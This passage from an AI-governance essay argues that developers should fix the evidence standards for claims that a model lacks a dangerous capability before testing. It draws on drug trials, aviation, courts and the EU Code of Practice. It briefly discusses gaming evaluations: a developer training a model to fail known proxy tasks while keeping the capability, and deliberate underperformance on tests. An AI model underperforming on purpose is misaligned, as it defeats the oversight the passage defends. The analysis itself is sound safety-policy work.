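A developer with an interest in the result can still choose a lax standard before testing, so somebody else has to approve it. Kaur recommends independent evaluation because it addresses a conflict of interest that "no methodological reform resolves", and wants the evaluators to judge whether a test's design is good enough for the claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends independent assessment when the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives make its own review hard to believe. All three conditions apply to a decision to publish a frontier model's weights.

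The people who write a document can't control what "know" means in later conversations. Chen quotes Ichikawa's view that people talking to each other are under pressure to settle on one standard for knowledge, and in effect decide together whether it is high or low. A test plan signed by both the developer and the reviewer makes that decision explicit for the two of them. Someone who reads the file a year later took no part in that decision, so they need to see the standard itself.

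### Drug trials, aircraft and courts

Other fields have long fixed their standards in advance and made them stricter where mistakes do more harm. According to Kaur, early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement that researchers register a trial's plan beforehand and make the trial large enough to detect the effects that matter.

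The closest medical parallel to an absence claim is a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Before seeing any data, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss of benefit that doctors could accept. For a drug that prevents deaths, the margin has to be small. It must also be smaller than the existing drug's whole benefit, or a drug that did nothing could pass.

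The US Food and Drug Administration used a similar method in 2008, when it worried that new diabetes drugs might damage the heart. It compared the rate of heart attacks and similar events in people taking the drug with the rate in a control group, and looked at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio. This had to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was still above 1.3, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show it was below that limit. The confidence level was the same at both stages, but the size of the harm to exclude changed. The agency later withdrew this guidance, but it is a good model for AI developers because it set different limits for different decisions before any company had results.

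Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may happen according to how severe its effects are. Under the usual guidance for large passenger aircraft, a "major" failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. Regulators derived the last figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them. That made about one system-caused accident per 10 million flight hours. Regulators took this as the permitted risk, assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the risk equally among them.

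No manufacturer could show this by flying, because reaching 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Manufacturers instead analyse the design, test its parts and add backups. The standard includes more than the number, because, as Chen notes, the rules also forbid designs in which a single event could cause a catastrophe, even if an engineer calculates that the event is very unlikely.

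Courts fix their standards before hearing any evidence. A claimant in a civil case usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, but a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The standards differ partly because mistakes in the two kinds of case do different amounts of harm. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury that wanted only to minimise expected harm should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. This is the reasoning behind Kaur's loss ratio, applied to verdicts.

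Standards of proof seem to require more than a high enough probability, though. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Each spectator is more likely than not to have got in without paying, but it seems wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against any of them on this evidence. In *The Reasonable and the Relevant* (2019), the philosopher Georgi Gardiner argues that a standard of proof determines which possibilities of error the evidence must address. A criminal court has to consider more remote possibilities than a civil court, but even a criminal court may ignore far-fetched ones. In the rodeo case, the organisers' evidence doesn't address the obvious possibility that the particular spectator they are suing paid.

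If every run of a capability test uses the same badly worded prompt, adding more runs won't correct the error the prompt causes. A standard for claims that a model lacks a capability therefore needs to list the ways the test could be wrong, as well as set an error rate.

Unlike drug companies and defendants, AI developers mostly choose their own standards. They also have no long accident record from which to derive a figure such as one in a billion.

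### What the EU Code and developers' frameworks fix

The main European requirements are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. The chapter covers most of what a fixed standard needs, in varying detail.

| What the developer needs to fix | What the Code requires |
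|---|---|
| Level of capability | Measurable tiers for each main risk, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Attackers to imitate | Elicitation at least as good as that of the misuse actors in the risk scenario |
| Allowance for error | A safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allows for problems such as weak elicitation |
| Consequences | A general description of the safeguards needed at each tier, and no release unless the risks are acceptable |
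| Expiry | A list of foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, an update if one occurs, and usually an update every six months for the developer's most capable models |
| Deadline | A confirmed framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |

The rules on expiry are the most useful because they require a developer to say in advance what would undermine its claim. The rule on the safety margin is much weaker because it gives no number and lets developers describe a risk with a word such as "moderate". The drafters were more exact about computer security, defining outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A similar definition for people who misuse a model would settle several of the claim parameters.

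Developers who define their criteria in advance can still adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that they can't. The deadlines for confirming a framework don't refer to testing, so a developer may already have results when it confirms one. It may also revise the framework later, as long as it records how and why. And since the Code requires a tier that the model hasn't reached, a developer whose model reaches the top tier can add a higher one.

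The Code also often requires "state-of-the-art" methods, and which methods qualify changes over time. This is sensible for elicitation, which keeps improving, but a developer that uses the phrase in its own standard should list the methods it means and date the list. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that the current requirements leave developers considerable discretion, and that regulators struggle to compare biological evaluations because the evaluations differ in methods, baselines and reporting formats. It recommends a standard format for uplift results and a named response for each capability threshold.

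Developers' own frameworks are vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most companies defined thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. None stated the probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't make clear how likely such harm would have to be for the company to refuse to proceed. The scores measure published commitments, so a company may be more careful in private than its score suggests.

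Stelling and colleagues also found that some standards had become less exact. Google DeepMind's framework once gave double the 2020 to 2024 rates as an example of substantially faster AI research. A later version referred only to "historical rates". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Both companies may have had good reasons, but neither clearly explained the changes.

Anthropic has usually explained changes to its policy, but its standards have often lacked the numbers readers need to check them. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A reader can't check that without knowing how far is sufficient. The third version dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic explained why at length. Mowshowitz,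 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the new version broke promises people had relied on in important decisions, and that its basic design principle was flexibility. This dispute is more about what Anthropic will do after a bad result than about how much evidence is needed to claim that a capability is absent. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has sections on the timing of risk reports and on external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

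Clauses about competitors make it harder to fix a standard. Stelling and colleagues quote an earlier Anthropic provision under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. A rival's progress isn't evidence of what Anthropic's own model can do. If the rival releases its model, the baseline may change, and the developer should then record a new claim instead of reporting that the old one now passes.

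Laws could make standards firmer or vaguer. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking them, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that can be fined for missing its own target has a reason to set a vague one. Regulators could avoid this by setting minimum standards themselves, as aviation regulators do.

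### Declaring and justifying assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For a model that already exists, these are the assumptions of the inability argument: that the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that their proxy tasks are valid, and that their elicitation was adequate.

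Barnett and Thiergart list more assumptions for claims about future models. Developers often test for a precursor, an easier skill that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. This assumes that the precursor is necessary for the dangerous skill, that it will appear early enough for developers to notice, and that they are tracking everything that could make the next model more capable. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to do this tracking, but that nobody can currently show rigorously that a precursor is necessary or will appear early enough. This is a strong reason for an absence claim to expire when the developer trains a new model.

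Barnett and Thiergart hold that a developer that can't justify its assumptions must not infer anything about the model beyond the specific tests, and that regulators could stop development. For high-risk systems, they require the assumptions to hold "with very high probability". Their proposal would prevent a developer from leaving its weakest assumption unstated. But "very high" isn't a specific threshold, so reviewers would need to decide on a figure, or on a list of doubts to resolve, before they read the justifications. Barnett and Thiergart also don't specify when a developer must declare its assumptions, and a developer that can wait until after testing can choose assumptions that suit the results.

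### Objections to a fixed standard

Testing often reveals possibilities that nobody foresaw. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can test only for capabilities they think of, and that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people would miss. A plan written beforehand can't include such a threat. If the developer treats the plan as complete, it may ignore an important discovery because the plan doesn't mention it.

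A plan written before testing can still set the minimum that the evidence must show, even though it may not cover every doubt that testing raises. If a tester finds halfway through that the model does much better with a code interpreter, the developer can add that possibility to the plan and test it. The developer should record the date and reason for the addition, so that readers can see which doubts it expected and which it discovered during testing.

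A fixed test also gives the developer something to train against. A developer that wants to show a dangerous capability is absent benefits when the model fails, so it could train the model to fail the known proxy tasks while leaving the capability intact. The developer should therefore fix the rule for choosing tasks and interpreting results, and somebody else should keep the tasks secret. Kaur wants independent bodies to hold test sets under controlled access. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes run a secure register for uplift studies, where independent reviewers would check each plan before data collection and outsiders couldn't read the sensitive parts.

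Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest a criterion for new proxy tasks. Researchers would place tasks in a common scheme and require a proxy to explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25). The developer could then replace an exposed proxy without changing the standard. But a quarter is low for a claim about severe harm, because a proxy could pass while leaving most of the variation unexplained.

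Another objection is that the stakes may change after testing. A pilot might grow from 50 users to 50,000, or a user might connect the model to laboratory equipment. The developer can address this by stating which uses the claim covers and when it expires. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* makes it a duty to limit reliance on a claim to what the evidence supports. It asks developers to supply evidence about capabilities and known limits, and deployers to justify applying that evidence to their own setting. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) finds that current frameworks give much guidance on what developers must do as capabilities rise, but little on who may obtain those capabilities.

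An expiry date on the claim is little help once the weights are public. Before the developer releases them, the claim has to cover the whole period for which the developer wants to rely on it, including techniques that people may invent later. If nobody can support a claim that long, the developer shouldn't treat a shorter one as sufficient.

The remaining objection is that a strict standard may make every absence claim fail. Suppose the limit is a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a dangerous release is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds are even. If an acceptable model succeeds half as often as a dangerous one, Kaur's method requires 13,806 runs without a success. An acceptable model would pass that test only about once in 1,000 tries, so the test wouldn't help anyone distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

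The developer can keep the same standard and use a better test. With a likelihood ratio test, a model can still pass after some successes if enough failures outweigh them, and it takes about 1,386 further runs to offset each success. Clearing a model at the acceptable rate would take about 45,000 runs on average. That is a lot of runs, but possible for an automated task. A trial with human participants could not be that large, so the developer would have to say that the trial can't support the claim.

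It is acceptable for the evidence to fall short, because the developer can then rely on safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, or offer less access. The developer should still calculate beforehand how likely an acceptable model is to pass, and look for other evidence if the chance is very small. Barnett and Thiergart would go further and accept that an unjustified assumption could stop development altogether. Whether that is reasonable depends on how bad a wrong claim would be, and is a policy question that the test plan can't settle.

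### Raising and lowering the standard

These replies suggest that anyone involved should be allowed to raise the standard during testing by giving a reason, but that lowering it should require a new review and new tests.

Statistics supports the asymmetry. Requiring a model to pass an extra test as well as the planned one can't raise the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, but relaxing the rule can raise it a lot. Suppose the plan requires 300 runs without a success, which a model at the 1% limit passes 5% of the time. If the developer would accept a single success whenever one occurred, that model would pass about 20% of the time. The developer might still report the 95% confidence stated in the written plan.

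Drug regulators apply a similarly asymmetric rule. If researchers plan a trial to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, they may normally claim that it is better if the results clearly show this. If they plan to show that it is better and fail, they normally can't claim that it is not much worse unless they set a margin for "not much worse" beforehand.

A standard that is easy to raise and hard to lower will tend to rise, and over several years the added requirements could make every claim fail. Anyone who asks to raise the standard should therefore name a specific way the claim could be wrong, explain how that error could affect the decision, and describe evidence that would resolve the doubt. Added requirements should lapse when the claim expires, unless a reviewer renews them.

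Sometimes the standard is wrong. Suppose the scoring script counts any output containing a certain phrase as a success, and the testers find that half of these outputs are refusals that quote the question. Correcting the script makes it easier to conclude that the model lacks the capability, but it makes no sense to keep a known error. The developer could ask a reviewer who hasn't seen the totals to write the corrected rule, then apply it to new runs. This is quick for an automated test. Fresh human trials can take months, so the reviewer should be able to limit the repeat to the part that the error affected.

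The developer may also make a weaker claim after a test fails. For example, a model that fails the standard for publishing its weights might still meet the one for monitored access. This doesn't lower the standard as long as the developer labels the new claim as different and reports the failed test. With those limits, the asymmetric rule is a good one because it lets the developer learn during testing but doesn't let the developer excuse a bad result.

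### A specification for the pilot and the release

The table fills in a specification for the pilot and the release of the weights. The values are invented, and a real developer would have to justify each one.

| Item | Pilot | Release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 approved users with no training in the field | Anyone, including specialists |
| Baseline | Web search | Web search |
| Permitted modifications | Prompts only | Prompts, scaffolding, added tools and fine-tuning |
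| Budget and period | 100 attempts each over three months | $100,000 of computing over five years |
| Limit on the success rate (p₀) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Error probability (α) | 5% | 1% |
| Loss ratio | 3, with even prior odds | 1,000, with even prior odds |
| Runs needed | 299 without a success | 13,806 without a success, plus about 1,386 for each success |
| Possibilities of error to exclude | Bad luck, weak prompting, a misleading proxy and deliberate underperformance | The same four, plus missing tools, lack of fine-tuning and later improvements |
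| Positive control | A model known to be able to do X succeeds in at least 30 of 300 attempts with the same prompts | A model only just able to do X succeeds with the same tools and fine-tuning methods |
| Who decides | A safety lead who has no responsibility for the product launch | The board, after outside reviewers have approved the plan and checked the results |
| Inconclusive result | More runs if some were refusals; after any success, no pilot without a new review and fresh tests | The weights stay private, and the developer may consider monitored access |
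| Permitted uses of the claim | This pilot only | Publishing the weights of this version only |
| Expiry | After three months, or at once if the users, tools or model version change or somebody gets the model to do X | A new review every six months, although nobody can recall the weights |

The pilot's limit is stricter than the 1 in 10 in the earlier example. At a rate just below 1 in 10, a user who spent all 100 attempts on X would almost certainly succeed. Even at 1 in 100, that user would probably succeed at least once. The claim alone therefore doesn't make the pilot safe. The decision also depends on careful selection of users and on staff who can stop the pilot, and the safety lead should record this. (The loss ratio is low for the same reason, because the developer can limit the damage if the claim is wrong.)

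A useful rule in the Code of Practice requires large companies seeking one of its presumptions of compliance to assign risk monitoring to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products. Few companies had such a post when Stelling and colleagues examined their frameworks. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail, and it was unclear whether that officer made decisions or advised the people who did.

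The 300 attempts can support the pilot if the team wrote the first column before the first run, the attempts were independent, none was a refusal, and the team has dealt with the other listed possibilities. Kaur's method needs only 219 clean runs with a loss ratio of 3 and even odds, so the 299 needed for the error probability is the stricter requirement. If the team wrote the column afterwards, readers might suspect that it chose the requirement of 299 to fit the 300 failures it already had. The easiest remedy would be to do another 299 runs.

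The same 300 attempts can't support the release, which would need 13,806. None of the 300 even count towards that total, because the testers used prompts alone, while the release claim covers tools and fine-tuning. Even 13,806 new runs wouldn't be enough by themselves, because the developer would also have to show that its whole set-up had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the capability. It is hard to see how anyone could currently show this for techniques that people may invent over the next five years.

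The pilot file should replace "We know it cannot do this" with a sentence such as:

"In 300 independent attempts with varied prompts and no added tools, this version never completed the proxy task. Before testing, we decided that a three-month monitored pilot with 50 untrained users would require a success rate below 1%, at 95% confidence, and this result meets that standard."

In the release file, the developer should write:

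"We have not ruled out that people with tools, fine-tuning and $100,000 of computing could get this model to do X. Our 300 attempts used only prompts, so they do not meet the standard for publishing the weights."

If somebody copies the pilot team's statement into the release file, the statement is still true, and the release reviewer can see that it concerns a different group of users and a limit ten times as high.
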